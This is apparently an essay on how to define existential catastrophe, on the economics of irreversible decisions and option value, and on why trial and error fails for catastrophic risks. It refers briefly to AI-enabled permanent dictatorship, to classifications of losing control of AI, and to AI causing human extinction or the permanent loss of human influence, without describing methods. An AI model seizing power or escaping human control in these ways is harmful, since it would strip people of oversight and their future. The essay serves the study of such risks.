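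| Chance of escape | Expected value left | Share destroyed | Catastrophe at a 50% threshold? | At a 90% threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 4.5 | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 18 | 80% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 54 | 40% | No | No |

Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of escaping the regime, and years later the regime closes the last way out. Expected value falls from 4.5 to 0. The loss is only 5% of the original 90, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord count it as a second existential catastrophe because it is all the expected value that remained. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises from 4.5 back to 90. They call such a gain an existential eucatastrophe, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The takeover still counts as a catastrophe because it destroyed most of the expected value when it happened.

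Measuring each loss against what remained just before it can miss a large cumulative loss. Ten separate events that each destroy 20% of the remaining expected value would together reduce the future's value from 90 to about 9.7, a loss of 89%, yet none would be an existential catastrophe even at the 50% threshold. We could treat the series as one event, but the definition gives no rule for when to do so. Peterson's threshold definition had the same problem with Austria's road deaths.

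### Loss judged afterwards or in advance

Another approach keeps permanence strict and classifies an event by its actual outcome. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. With a 5% chance of escape, the takeover would then have a 95% chance of being an existential catastrophe, and the people living under the regime could not know whether it was one. Preventing such takeovers would still reduce existential risk, because on either approach risk depends on what might happen.

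She thinks this definition is reasonable, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, and the short delay changes who is born afterwards. A century later, one of those people sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Helping the stranger brought about the loss, so it seems to count as an existential catastrophe. We could avoid this by counting only harm within the event itself, as the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami are part of the tsunami. But almost all the harm of a permanent dictatorship, or of extinction, lies in the ages that follow, so this would exclude the cases the definition is meant to cover. We could instead require the loss to be reasonably predictable, but then it seems simpler to use expected value.

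For the expected-value approach, Greaves gives an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe when

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is the value of how things turn out, and p is the set of probabilities that the evaluator's evidence supports. p_C is the same set after we suppose that C happens, and p_X is the set after we suppose that humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly (X). The fraction α could be 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She does not mind that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept is vague in the same way.

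If extinction has a value of 0, the inequality gives the same answers as the table. It also covers futures worse than extinction. A takeover that leads to lasting misery worth −30 destroys 120 units of value, or 133% of the 90 that extinction would destroy.

The inequality works only if extinction would be a great loss. Suppose someone thinks that humanity's survival is only 0.01 units better than its painless end. With α at 50%, any loss of more than 0.005 units is then an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that people with such views would need a different benchmark. These include people who give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, and people who think humans do more harm to other animals than good to themselves. Many of them would still regard a permanent world dictatorship as a catastrophe.

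### The secret lock-in

The inequality does not define what it means to suppose that C happens. Greaves tests two answers on a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it within a lifetime. Only the regime's inner circle knows that advanced AI has made its rule permanent. The question is whether it would be another existential catastrophe if everyone else found out.

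Say that before the discovery people give a permanent lock-in a probability of 20%, and that the future is worth 0 if the regime is locked in and 90 if it is not. The expected value is 0.8 × 90 = 72. The two ways of supposing that people make the discovery give very different results:

- Conditioning is what we do when we learn something: we discard every possibility in which people never find such evidence and rescale the rest. If the evidence is good enough to raise the probability of lock-in to 99%, expected value falls to 0.9. The discovery has destroyed almost 99% of it and counts as an existential catastrophe.
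- Imaging asks what would happen if people found the evidence. We move the probability of each discarded possibility to whatever would have come about in its place. Finding evidence does not lock the regime in, so the 80% moves to cases in which the regime is still vulnerable and the evidence is misleading. Expected value stays at 72, and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

The same distinction appears in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Leaving the thousand is strong evidence that the million is there but does not cause it to be there. Conditioning therefore favours taking only the closed box, whereas imaging favours taking both.

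Greaves prefers imaging, because the discovery seems to be evidence of an earlier catastrophe. She does not think that treating the discovery itself as a catastrophe would do much practical harm. People plausibly could not make bad news about the regime less likely without also making good news less likely, so nobody would spend money on avoiding the discovery. Imaging still counts any damage that the news itself causes, such as the loss if the resistance gave up on hearing it but would otherwise have had a chance.

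We could avoid the choice by using objective chances. An existential catastrophe would then happen between two dates if the chances at the later date gave the future a much lower expected value than the chances at the earlier one. The chance of escape collapses when the regime installs its technology, whether or not anyone knows about it, and the later discovery does not change that chance. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also had objective probabilities in mind. Because this version compares two dates, it can also count the ten small losses as one catastrophe if the dates are far enough apart.

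It is hard to say which chances the definition should use. The chances in fundamental physics may all be 0 or 1, so the definition has to use those of some higher-level theory. But chemistry, psychology and the social sciences describe the world at different levels, and it is unclear which level is right. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities largely for this reason.

Definitions that measure loss by changes in probability have difficulty with past catastrophes. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the evidence in 2023 already includes it. Supposing that it happened then changes no probabilities, so it appears to involve no loss. The natural answer is to use the probabilities from just before the takeover.

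### Whether lost potential means lost expected value

Greaves argues that loss of potential, properly understood, is the same as loss of expected value. She reaches this view by considering three meanings of "potential".

If humanity's potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, even extinction might not destroy it, because perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. A freak quantum fluctuation might restore an extinct humanity. The same problem arises in the more ordinary case of a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future may be as good as it was before the takeover, so by this definition the takeover has destroyed no potential.

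Potential could instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. This definition excludes too much, since people fear a permanent dictatorship because they do not expect humanity to act well. The remaining option is to define potential as the expected value of the future given how humanity is likely to act, including the probabilities of folly and tyranny.

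Her conclusion is best taken as advice on how to use the word, because Bostrom's definition can still give different answers. Suppose there is a 9% chance of a future worth 1,000 and a 91% chance of one worth nothing, for an expected value of 90. An event that guarantees a future worth 80 destroys 11% of the expected value but 92% of the best case. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom compares humanity with its most optimistic potential, so merely failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to reserve "catastrophe" for events.

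### Where probability comes in

None of these definitions requires an existential catastrophe to be improbable. Bostrom's two papers rate probability separately from scope and severity, and the inequality measures the damage given that the event happens. Early extinction would be an existential catastrophe whether its probability was one in a million or 99%.

Probability does, however, turn permanence into a matter of degree. If an event would destroy a fraction f of the future's value unless humanity recovers, if recovery would restore all of it, and if the probability of no recovery is q, then the event destroys

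f × q

of the expected value. When f is 1, a 50% threshold means that the loss must be more likely than not to be permanent. When f is 0.6 and q is 0.8, the product is 0.48, just short of that threshold.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which classifies ways in which people might lose control of AI systems, treats permanence as a natural boundary between existential catastrophes and events that are ultimately reversible. This works for extinction but less well for Parfit's war that kills 99% of humanity. Nobody can be sure whether the survivors would rebuild after a disaster without precedent, so the classification depends on an estimate of their chances. With a threshold of 50% of expected value lost, a 70% chance of full recovery makes the war a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because it destroys 30% of the expected value. A 40% chance makes it existential, because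 the loss is 60%.

Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can also depend on how likely it already was. Adding some numbers to a model of Greaves's illustrates this. Suppose humanity will have either a splendid future worth 100 or a stagnant one worth 10, and extinction is worth 0. If stagnation has a probability of 10%, the expected value is 91, and stagnation would destroy 89% of it. If stagnation has a probability of 99%, the expected value is 10.9, and stagnation would destroy just 8%. If the threshold is a 50% loss of expected value, stagnation qualifies only if its probability beforehand is below about 89%. An event therefore doesn't need a low probability to qualify, but a disaster short of extinction can fail to qualify because it was already very likely.

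Greaves's preferred definition restores the word "permanent". She supports this with an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, who all live in torment and have no descendants. After 2200, life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as great as in extinction, but the torment ends within two centuries, and she thinks a definition might usefully exclude such cases.

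If "permanent" means that an event lowers expected welfare across the whole of the future, judged from when it happens, then the regime's takeover still counts as permanent even if humanity later escapes. The sadist's crime does not count, because it leaves expected welfare after 2200 unchanged.

### Why only drastic losses count

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) starts from Bostrom's definition and questions its focus on "drastic" losses of potential. It criticises maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In one hypothetical case, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at every later date.

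If the future without such a government is worth 100 when humanity survives, its expected value is 99. With the government, the value is 95. Maxipok favours the government because it removes the existential risk, even though the expected value is 4 lower. The 5% loss is permanent and affects everyone who will ever live, but it is far below any plausible value of α.

Bostrom conceded that the concept of existential risk is less useful if possible futures range continuously from bad to good instead of being mostly very good or very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* first supports a continuous range with the example of a stable dictatorship, under which the future's value might fall anywhere between the worst and the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. The paper relies more on two general arguments. The first is that different groups may divide the future's resources between them. The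 second is that a sharp split between very good and very bad futures is hard to defend once we account for moral and factual uncertainty.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter online version of the argument, doubts that the middle of the range matters so much. The commenter's intuition is that most arrangements that could be locked in, and that would move us away from the best outcomes, would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible and so would themselves be existential catastrophes. The commenter allows exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its share well and one that does not. Neither side can show how the values of possible futures are distributed. Either way, the world government has lower expected value, and no one has to decide which losses are drastic to reach that conclusion.

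### Whose values decide

All these calculations require a value for each future, and people disagree about what makes a future good. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the leading definitions belong to a "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines the views that exploring posthuman ways of living has value, that we should maximise total well-being, and that effects on the far future often matter most. They suspect that few people hold all three.

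Cremer and Kemp's best example comes from Bostrom's four classes. If people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, humanity would never reach technological maturity. Under Bostrom's scheme, this would count as permanent stagnation, and so as an existential catastrophe, the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this hard to accept. They argue that relying on an unpopular view is risky when its conclusions affect everybody, though they do not claim that such a view must be false.

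Cremer and Kemp are also dissatisfied with Ord's more neutral wording. He counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a loss of potential, but they think he does not explain why people who prize virtue, freedom or equality should agree. Ord also proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that we cannot tell which dangers threaten our potential until we know what it is. They allow that this matters less for some dangers, such as a nuclear winter, which almost nobody wants to live through.

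Cremer and Kemp also complain that the definitions are too vague for a rigorous risk assessment, because they don't specify how much of the potential must be lost or how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. Greaves's later inequality combines these two questions into one, but the value of α is still a matter of choice. Cremer and Kemp also call the line between global and existential catastrophes hazy and arbitrary because nobody understands societies well enough to say which disasters would change humanity's long-term course. Economists struggle to forecast GDP even a year ahead. An expected value calculation can include this ignorance as a probability of recovery, but doesn't provide a reliable figure for it.

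The 2024 version of *Democratising Risk* concludes that any definition based on loss of value ties the field to a particular group's values. It proposes separating the study of how extinction or a global catastrophe might happen from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society.

Bostrom had already answered part of this in his 2013 paper. He acknowledges that the concept is partly evaluative, since flawed realisation and subsequent ruination both require a judgement about value, but argues that very different moral outlooks support preventing existential catastrophes. The philosopher Robert Adams, for instance, sees the human future as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty, and others believe that we should pass on what our ancestors left us. Bostrom adds that if we are unsure what is valuable, we have reason to keep our options open. But as Cremer and Kemp point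 out, people who agree that extinction would be bad may still disagree about which surviving societies would be catastrophes, and keeping options open requires a view about which options are worth keeping.

Greaves does not discuss their paper, but defends evaluative definitions on other grounds. Greaves argues that people discuss these events because they would be so bad, and that premature extinction, the only purely descriptive definition in use, leaves out too many of them. Once ethical discussion has identified particular events, such as a lock-in caused by AI, scientists who want to avoid value judgements can study those events.

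Under her inequality, people also don't have to call a billion fair and sustainable years a catastrophe. Someone who cares most about equality could value that future almost as highly as the best one, while someone who cares most about posthuman lives could give it almost no value. The two may therefore disagree about the probability of existential catastrophe even if they agree on every fact. This makes Ord's estimate of one in six hard to interpret without knowing which futures he would count as existential catastrophes. According to Cremer and Kemp, the media have repeatedly reported it as a probability of extinction.

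Separate estimates would avoid some of this confusion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats any of three outcomes as an existential catastrophe: the death of all humans, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. Readers who disagree about the value of a future without human influence could still use a separate estimate for extinction.

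## How irreversibility changes a decision when more can be learned

Definitions of existential catastrophe refer to permanence because a lasting loss is larger than a temporary one. Economists have a second reason to treat irreversible acts differently, which applies to losses of any size. Someone who takes an irreversible step gives up the chance to choose differently after learning more, and this counts against the step in addition to any harm it does.

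Two 1974 papers set out this result. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked whether planners should preserve a redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases the planners don't know how much people will value the forest later, and they can't bring it back if people turn out to value it highly. Analysts often replace the uncertain future value with its average and then decide at once. Henry showed that planners who do this choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are risk-neutral (they care only about average outcomes).

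### A project that may be harmful

In an invented example, a project yields a benefit of 10 but has a 10% chance of also causing an irreversible loss of 80. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 8.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act now | 10 − 0.1 × 80 | 2 |
| Wait, and learn whether the project is harmful | 0.9 × 8 | 7.2 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 8 − 0.1 × 80 | 0 |
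| Act now, if the harm would cost only 5 to undo | 10 − 0.1 × 5 | 9.5 |

Waiting is worth more than three times as much as acting now, because a planner who waits can drop the project in the one case in ten where it is harmful. Acting now still has a positive expected value, so a planner who asked only whether the project was worthwhile would go ahead without waiting.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define the value of this flexibility as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as

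E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b])

where E stands for the expected value, a is the value of going ahead later and b is the value of not going ahead. Here a is either 8 or −72, and b is 0. A planner who learns the truth first gets 8 or 0, which averages 7.2. A planner who has to choose without knowing gets 0 on average either way, so the quasi-option value is 7.2. It can never be negative, since someone who learns the truth is free to ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

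The quasi-option value differs from the gain from waiting, which is 7.2 − 2 = 5.2 because acting now was already worth 2. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the term for the gain from waiting, which can be negative. If the chance of harm is only 1%, for example, acting now is worth 9.2 and waiting is worth 7.92, because learning still adds 0.72 but delaying takes away 2.

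*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) gives the general rule for business investment, which is that a firm should go ahead only when deferring the project would cost more than the information is worth. In the example, waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of harm exceeds about 2.8%. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility reduces an act's net benefit, which planners then weigh in the usual way. They did not claim that people should avoid every irreversible act.

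The last row of the table shows how much the decision depends on the loss being irreversible. If the harm would cost only 5 to undo, a planner who waited and learned that the project was harmful would still go ahead, since 8 − 5 leaves a gain of 3. The information would not change the decision, so waiting a year for it would be a waste. Waiting is better only when the repair cost is above 28. The argument therefore applies even to harms that can be undone, provided the repair cost is high compared with the loss from waiting.

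None of this requires a dislike of risk. Fisher points out that an older concept of "option value" in environmental economics does depend on risk aversion, and can be positive or negative. He also shows that Arrow and Fisher's result is formally equivalent to a later theory of business investment by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm that builds a factory gives up the option to wait and see whether prices rise, and that option has value only if the firm would learn something by waiting.

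The result is most certain for all-or-nothing choices. When planners can also choose the scale of a project, the prospect of learning does not always favour a smaller start. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it fails for people who strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

Few studies have estimated the size of this effect in practice, and their results vary a lot. According to the OECD, a study of forests in Costa Rica found that the effect justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit people in other countries. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation respondents implicitly wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what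 they would pay for the improvement. Neither case involved a loss close to a catastrophe, so both are a poor guide to how much the effect matters for catastrophic risks.

### What "irreversible" means

In the example, a single number, 80, represents the irreversible loss. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes several things people might mean by "irreversible".

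In the plainest sense, a loss is irreversible if restoring what was there before is impossible or extremely difficult. Most things can be restored with enough money or effort, so irreversibility is a matter of degree and one aspect of how serious a harm is. It does not justify precautions on its own, because an irreversible loss can be trivial, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth.

Economists use "irreversible" to describe sunk costs, which nobody can recover. Option value depends on this sense of the word, because a person who sinks a cost gives up the chance to wait for better information.

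In a third sense, from environmental ethics, people who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean that nothing else could take its place. An artificial watercourse would not replace a wild river for someone who values the river's origins and history. Sunstein stresses that such things are not infinitely valuable, since people accept trade-offs involving them. But anyone who considers a species irreplaceable may doubt that its loss, or the loss of humanity, belongs on the same scale as a project's benefit of 10. Sunstein replies that whoever decides still places at least an implicit value on the loss, and should do so with a proper understanding of what would disappear.

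Irreversibility also appears in versions of the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein uses option value to derive a more specific version, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which states that regulators should pay extra to keep the ability to prevent an irreversible loss when they are unsure how likely or how large it is.

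American environmental law requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they commit to it. In a 1989 case, Judge Stephen Breyer argued that courts deciding whether to halt a project should consider that officials are reluctant to tear down something half-built. If an agency started building first, the study would come too late to make much difference, even if the project could still be physically reversed. An injunction works like the year of waiting in the earlier example, provided that someone carries out the study.

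### Waiting forecloses things too

Sunstein says that environmentalists use "irreversible harm" to mean a large and lasting change for the worse. He accepts the objection that every choice is irreversible in some sense, but their meaning is narrower. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else, and if a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody will have the oil when they otherwise would have had it.

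This answer deals with holidays, but not with cases in which waiting might itself cause a large and lasting loss. American courts faced this problem when they still presumed that environmental harm was irreparable, and they made an exception where stopping a project would itself do irreparable environmental harm. For example, an injunction against using a logging road could keep crews from removing diseased trees, and infection could then spread through the forest.

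Climate policy has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Posner argued for cutting emissions early because greenhouse gases accumulate in the atmosphere, and a cut now is like buying an option to stop the warming more cheaply later. Other writers have used irreversibility to argue for delay, since money spent on equipment to reduce emissions cannot be recovered either. Some ways of reducing emissions also carry their own irreversible risks, and Sunstein gives nuclear power as an example. He concludes that the losses from warming justify the investment, but he bases this on the likelihood and size of the losses on both sides, since irreversibility alone does not settle the question.

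Suppose the project in the worked example would protect people from some other threat, and waiting a year exposes them to a probability s of an irreversible loss of 80. Waiting is then worth 7.2 − 80s. Acting now is better if s exceeds 6.5%, even though waiting would still reveal whether the project is harmful.

Delay can also miss an opportunity altogether, as the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. The post adds that delay can beat acting now only if people expect to decide with better information later or expect the act to become more beneficial. One reason to expect better decisions, according to Sunstein, is that future generations will almost certainly be richer and more knowledgeable. He also notes that people sometimes do better by giving up flexibility, as when a country deters attacks by committing in advance to a response.

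Stefánsson asks whether postponing is one of the available options or a decision about when to choose. The arithmetic is the same either way, as long as the planner counts what the delay puts at risk. He suggests that if the drawbacks of waiting are too great, the planner might instead choose an option that allows a change of plan when evidence arrives.

### Caution near a state with no exit

Irreversibility can change the best choice even when there is nothing left to learn. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves from state to state and each action has fixed odds of leading to each next state. The agent's position is a number, and if it falls to 0 or below, the agent enters a catastrophic state it can never leave.

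At each step the agent chooses between a safe move and a gamble. Its reward is the change in its position, and it maximises the expected total with later rewards discounted by 5% per step. It is risk-neutral. In Chen's main growth example, the safe move always adds 1. The gamble adds 24 with probability 65% and subtracts 30 with probability 35%, an average gain of

0.65 × 24 − 0.35 × 30 = 5.1

An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore always gamble, but the optimal agent plays safe in the 30 positions nearest the catastrophe, where losing the gamble would lead to it.

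The agent plays safe near the edge because entering the catastrophic state ends all future gains and brings a further loss of 100. Far from the edge, its discounted future is worth about 5.1/0.05 = 102. At position 20, the gamble earns an average of 4.1 more than the safe move on that step, but it carries a 35% chance of losing all later gains. An agent that doesn't dislike risk can therefore look risk-averse to someone who sees only its individual choices.

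The caution disappears when every option makes things worse on average. In Chen's example of decline, the safe move subtracts 16, while the gamble adds 30 with probability 40% and subtracts 50 with probability 60%, an average loss of 18. The agent gambles in the 16 positions nearest the catastrophe, because the safe move from there would lead to catastrophe immediately. In all 69 declining cases that Chen tested, the agent gambled when it was next to the catastrophe. An irreversible state therefore justifies caution when the cautious option leads somewhere better. If the cautious option also leads to catastrophe, a gamble may be the best choice available. This is a more extreme form of the objection about waiting.

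The optimal agent knows all the odds from the start, so it has no reason to wait for information. Chen also trained an agent that had to learn the odds by trial and error. It valued each position nearly the same as the optimal agent did, with a correlation of 0.98 in the growth example. But it had up to 500,000 runs to learn from. The catastrophe was irreversible within a run, but it ended only that run, and the agent could use what it had learned in the next one.

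### When only the act reveals the danger

In the worked example, people learned the truth after a year of delay, and learning it put nobody in danger. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, because the information does not come from the project. Under dependent learning, people can get the information only by carrying out at least part of the project. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site off the California coast holds enough oil to sell.

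They think that independent learning is more common where the uncertainty is about environmental damage. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. Such research is not worth doing if it costs more than the information is worth. In the example, planners could spend up to 5.2 on research, on top of the cost of the delay, before acting now became the better choice.

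Now suppose that the planners can learn the truth only from a pilot. The pilot takes a year, so it reduces the benefit to 8 just as waiting does. If the project is harmful, the pilot itself sets off the full loss with probability r. Its expected value is

0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × r × 80 = 7.2 − 8r

The pilot is better than acting at once when r is below 0.65, and better than never acting when r is below 0.9. Acting at once is the better of those two alternatives, so the pilot is worth running only when r is below 0.65. That limit is surprisingly high. A pilot of a harmful project could be more likely than not to cause the loss and still be worth running, because the full project would be certain to cause it.

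With a loss of 800, acting at once is worth 10 − 80 = −70, so the pilot should be compared with never acting, which is worth 0. The pilot is worth 7.2 − 80r, which is positive only if r is below 0.09. For any loss above 100, r must be below 72 divided by the loss for the pilot to be worthwhile. That limit is 0.009 for a loss of 8,000 and 0.000009 for a loss of 8 million.

The planners would also need some reason to believe that r was that low. If this was the first pilot, they would have no record of earlier ones to rely on, and with a limit of nine in a million, even a small error in their estimate could matter. The calculation also favors the pilot by assuming that it gives a clear answer and that any damage appears before the full project begins.

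The decision then depends largely on how small a pilot can be and still provide useful information. The economist A. Myrick Freeman, whose article Fisher and Hanemann were answering, assumed that any development would reveal everything, which favours doing as little as possible. Fisher and Hanemann reply that more development may provide more information, in which case a larger trial could be better. Economists who model stepwise adoption replace the single pilot with a series of small expansions. For a catastrophic risk, a larger trial may also mean a higher r, so the most informative pilots could be too dangerous to run.

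Waiting avoids this problem only if the planners can get information without acting. If they learn nothing during a year's delay, the original project is worth 0 at the end of the year, compared with 2 at the start. If they cannot answer the question through research and the pilot is too dangerous, they have to use the evidence they already have to choose between carrying out the full project and giving it up.

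## The case that trial and error cannot teach about these risks

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom argues that humanity cannot approach existential risks by trial and error. People learned to handle dangerous animals, poisonous foods, earthquakes and influenza by suffering them many times and adjusting. He calls it the reactive approach to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience. This approach fails for an existential catastrophe because nobody can use the lesson afterwards. Bostrom wants people to foresee new kinds of threat and prevent them before the first case, accepting the expense and moral drawbacks of doing so. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky took the opposing view, that societies become safer mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes.

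Four arguments support Bostrom's side. Nobody can repeat a fatal trial, rare failures take too many trials to measure, engineers often cannot test a complete system without putting it to use, and the test itself may be the hazard. These arguments rule out different kinds of experiment, although people often treat them as one. Some also apply to disasters that humanity would easily survive.

### No second attempt

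The argument about fatal trials only rules out learning from a completed existential catastrophe. People can still learn from trials that go well and from less severe failures. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that the impacts of small meteors help scientists estimate the probability of one large enough to destroy humanity. He adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

A milder event is evidence about a severe one only if something connects the two. Large and small meteors obey the same mechanics, so the connection between them is fairly secure. A dictatorship that collapsed after ten years is much weaker evidence about one that could last forever, because the second might lack whatever brought down the first.

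An error can also prevent any further trials without killing everyone. People living under a permanent world dictatorship might understand how it came to power, but they would have no way of using what they had learned.

### Too many trials

A shortage of trials is a problem even when every failure is survivable. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg described this problem in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). He used "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

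One of his examples is the genetic effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, about the yearly dose that regulators then accepted for members of the public, raises the rate by 0.5%. But detecting that increase directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, and 195 million at 60%.

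Weinberg notes that an experiment with a dose about 30 times higher would need only about 10 million mice, since the number required falls roughly with the square of the effect. But extrapolating from the high dose to the low one is difficult. He cites indirect evidence that the effect of a low dose may grow with the square of the dose. If that held all the way up to 30 roentgens, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by only 0.0025%, 200 times less than the proportional rule predicts.

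Weinberg's other example is a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimate its probability by listing the sequences of failures that could cause one and combining the known failure rates of the components. He gives one in ten million per reactor per year as the sort of figure this produces. He distrusts such figures, partly because they are so small and partly because nobody can prove that the list is complete. Checking the figure directly would require running, say, 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

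Even that might not be enough, as a standard piece of statistics shows. Suppose that each of n independent trials has the same unknown probability p of failure, and that none of them fails. A record this clean has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

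p ≈ 3/n

We therefore need about three million disaster-free trial-years to show with 95% confidence that a disaster has a probability below one in a million a year. If a new aircraft completes 3,000 hours of test flights without an accident, we can conclude only that its accident rate is below one per thousand hours. Weinberg's imaginary reactors would provide ten million reactor-years. If none of them had an accident, the upper bound would be three in ten million a year, which is three times the engineers' figure. If the engineers' figure were exactly right, there would also be a 63% chance of at least one accident during those ten million reactor-years.

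A safe system can fail such a test. A system with a true rate of one failure per ten million trial-years, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of at least one failure over three million trial-years. With one failure on record, reaching the same bound takes about 4.7 million trial-years in total, and people can continue the test only if they survive the failure.

The rule also depends on the trials being independent. Three million machines running for one year would provide three million trial-years if they failed independently, but one faulty software update could bring them all down together. For a global disaster, there is only one world to observe, so trial-years accumulate at one per year while the technology that creates the risk keeps changing. A record can also look clean because a failure would have left nobody to record it.

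The 3/n bound uses only the number of trials. Someone who also has a well-tested theory of why the disaster cannot happen may need few trials or none to be confident that the risk is small. But the arithmetic rules out measuring a very low rate by counting failures of the whole system. Parts that fail more often are easier to measure. For example, about 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show that a valve fails less than once in a thousand uses.

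Weinberg left many questions to experiment. He regarded it as settled science that a boiling water reactor would suffer a catastrophe if every safety rod failed just as the turbine tripped, unless engineers had added other protection. Whether all the rods could ever fail together was a trans-scientific question, and experts disagreed about it. Small-scale experiments at Idaho Falls had recently cast doubt on the emergency cooling systems of another type of reactor. Specialists disputed the results, but Weinberg expected further experiment and analysis to settle the dispute.

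He also described a way to manage without knowing what 150 millirems of radiation did to people. By 1972 engineers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the radiation that the original standards allowed, and regulators were lowering the standards to match. These changes made the question less important, although nobody had answered it.

### No full rehearsal

A third difficulty, which would remain even if failures were common and easy to observe, is that some devices are too large and last too long for engineers to learn from a prototype. Engineers usually build a full-scale prototype of something as small as a jet engine and fix its faults before production or on the early models. Weinberg points out that they cannot do this for the Aswan Dam or a large plutonium breeder reactor. Such a device may be in service for a hundred years, so even if they built a prototype, it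 would make little sense to wait for its weaknesses to appear before starting on the next one. Engineers instead allow for what they don't know by making the structure stronger than their calculations require.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) takes its examples from spaceflight. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. A vacuum chamber on Earth could reproduce some of the flight's conditions, but not eleven months of weightlessness.

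Engineers can partly make up for the lack of a trial run by building systems that they can correct later, but the means of correction can also break. The Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio on the surface of Mars. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to improve how it managed its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and nobody was able to contact the lander again.

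In these cases, no conclusive test is possible before use, but engineers can still test parts and learn from use. After the loss of Mars Observer, for example, NASA's engineers could apply the lesson to later probes. The lack of a conclusive test is much more serious when the first failure in use could prevent any further attempt.

### When the test is the danger

Some tests can cause the disaster they are supposed to help prevent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test of its backup cooling. In principle, a reactor can be tested in stages, and a stage that goes slightly wrong need not destroy it. For other hazards, keeping the test small may offer little protection. An engineered virus that spreads easily between people might cause a pandemic even if it escaped from a small trial.

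Bostrom describes an experiment that accidentally created a danger. Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice produced a modified mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, so in one sense this was a safe way to learn about a terrible possibility. But scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier, and the researchers had published their work openly, so the information was itself a hazard.

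He similarly argues that although current physical theories imply a particle accelerator cannot set off a process that destroys the Earth, physicists run experiments because they do not fully know what will happen.

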